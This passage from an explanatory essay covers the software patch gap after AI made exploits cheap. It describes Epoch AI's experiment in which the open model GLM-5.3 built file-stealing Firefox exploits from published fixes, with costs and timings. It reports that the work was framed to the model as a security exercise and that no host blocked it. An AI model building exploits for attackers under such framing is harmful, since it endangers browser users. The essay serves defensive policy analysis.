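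An organisation that ran GitLab on its own servers had two days to install the fix, whereas Windows users had 59 days before the WannaCry attack. One security executive worried most that attackers would fake a colleague's approval of a code change, which could let them slip malicious code into software that other companies trust and install.

WatchTowr saw attempts on decoys, so its report doesn't show how many real servers attackers damaged. It also doesn't show that the attackers used AI. They can't have used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai published the weights six days later.

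### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox and Chrome

Two months later, Epoch AI showed that someone with an open-weight model could attack a complete browser. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and asked it to build a web page that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who merely opened it. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out.

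Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest took 12. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work.

The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the Firefox project's spending, which came to more than $100,000, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for a first success and less for later ones. If one skilled group built the set-up and shared it, everyone else could start near the lower price.

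The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, previously unpublished flaw. Mozilla's earlier searches with Mythos Preview had missed it, or it had been introduced since. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder, at least until someone finds another flaw that can take its place.

Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Google Chrome and failed. They don't regard this as strong evidence that the browser is safe from such attacks. The attack might have succeeded with better instructions or a more capable open model.

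The experiment is good evidence that an attacker no longer needs rare expertise or access to a closed model to use the patch gap in a major browser. It doesn't show how often criminals will do so. They would have only a few days before the next update, and would then need a new exploit. This suits a spy watching one journalist better than a fraudster who needs thousands of victims. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

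### Ways to shorten the gap

Mozilla and Google now release browser updates every week. The table shows how much this helps, assuming developers publish a fix at a random time and include it in the next release. It gives the average number of days between an attacker finishing an exploit and users being able to get the fix.

| Time the attacker needs | Release every 28 days | Release every 7 days |
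|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 | 0 |
| 2 days | 12.1 | 1.8 |
| 12 hours | 13.5 | 3.0 |

Weekly releases stop an attacker who needs two weeks to exploit a flaw. Against one who needs two days, they reduce the exposed time by 85 percent but can't eliminate it. Users still have to install each update after its release. Frequent releases also leave less time for testing, so a project without automated tests may break its users' software more often.

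Developers can keep a fix private until they ship it, which would have removed the whole period that Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox relied on. Secrecy is harder for open-source projects because volunteers check one another's work in public. A fix to a shared component may also have to go to dozens of companies before anyone announces it, and any of them could leak it. Secrecy ends on the day of release in any case, when an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

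*Automatic updates* shorten the final step. They work well for browsers, which can restart in seconds, but many owners don't trust them on important machines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The attackers behind the NotPetya malware hid it in updates to an accounting program. The software developer jyn, in an essay written soon after the release of GLM-5.3, wants critical systems to update often, but only when somebody is physically present. That would protect a power company from a hijacked update, but staff would have to visit every site.

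Maintainers need help with the work AI has created. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has put $35 million in credits for its models towards organisations that help open-source maintainers. Credits are useful for checking reports and drafting patches, but they don't pay volunteers for the hours they spend reviewing them. Patches still need review because those written by AI can introduce new flaws. jyn argues that companies should hire engineers mainly to check, fix and deploy, since finding flaws is now easy.

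Software with fewer flaws would need fewer patches. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting the most exposed parts of programs in languages that prevent common memory mistakes, and adding protections that make whole classes of flaw useless to attackers. These are probably the most durable remedies, but they do little for software that people installed ten years ago.

### Who gets left behind

A head start helps only the organisations that can use it. Anthropic said that, for most of the partners it added in June, a serious attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with such organisations is sensible, since repairs by a large supplier also protect its customers. But it leaves out a small company whose software runs only in 30 local hospitals.

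jyn names hospitals and local governments as the least likely to find money for the work. The essay proposes public grants, and legal deadlines for fixing known flaws that depend on the risk. A deadline without money could make a small hospital choose between a fine and a new nurse, so the two measures belong together.

Some machines can't be patched quickly, or at all. Xiao and colleagues point to factory controls, medical devices and internet-connected appliances. Their owners may be able to switch them off only a few times a year, or the supplier may have gone out of business. jyn remarks that a new Linux patch doesn't help a power company that runs a 2012 version of Windows.

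If nobody will ever patch a device, replacing it is the only complete remedy. This can be very expensive, so a hospital will be reluctant to discard a working scanner. In the meantime, it can disconnect the scanner from the internet and from most of its own network, but doctors may then be unable to view scans from their desks. Buyers can avoid some of this problem in future by requiring suppliers to provide security updates for as long as the buyers expect to use a device.

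One way AI hurts these owners is by making many more devices worth attacking. When each exploit took an expert weeks to build, attackers had little reason to bother with an obscure device, but an exploit can now be built for $2,000 or less.

### Dangers that no patch removes

Software suits defensive acceleration unusually well, because the same model can find a flaw for the software's owner, and a patch can then remove it everywhere at little cost. Preparing for a new virus takes longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December. Those 11 months were extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but more than twice as long as the 140 days between the start of Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. A government that wants to use an adaptation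 buffer to prepare for pandemics would do better to focus on measures that work against many viruses, such as better ventilation and stocks of masks.

A short head start can still help where the defence is software. The researchers who found that AI-designed proteins could get past DNA screening worked with the developers of the screening programs to improve them before publishing. A few suppliers could install the improvements without the public having to do anything.

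Defenders have even less to patch when the target is a person. A bank can protect customers against cloned voices within a week by telling its staff to call them back before moving money. Protection against fake nudes depends on websites, the police and the law, which adapt more slowly. OpenAI showed its image generator DALL-E 2 to the public in April 2022, and Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion four months later. The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply more than four years after that.
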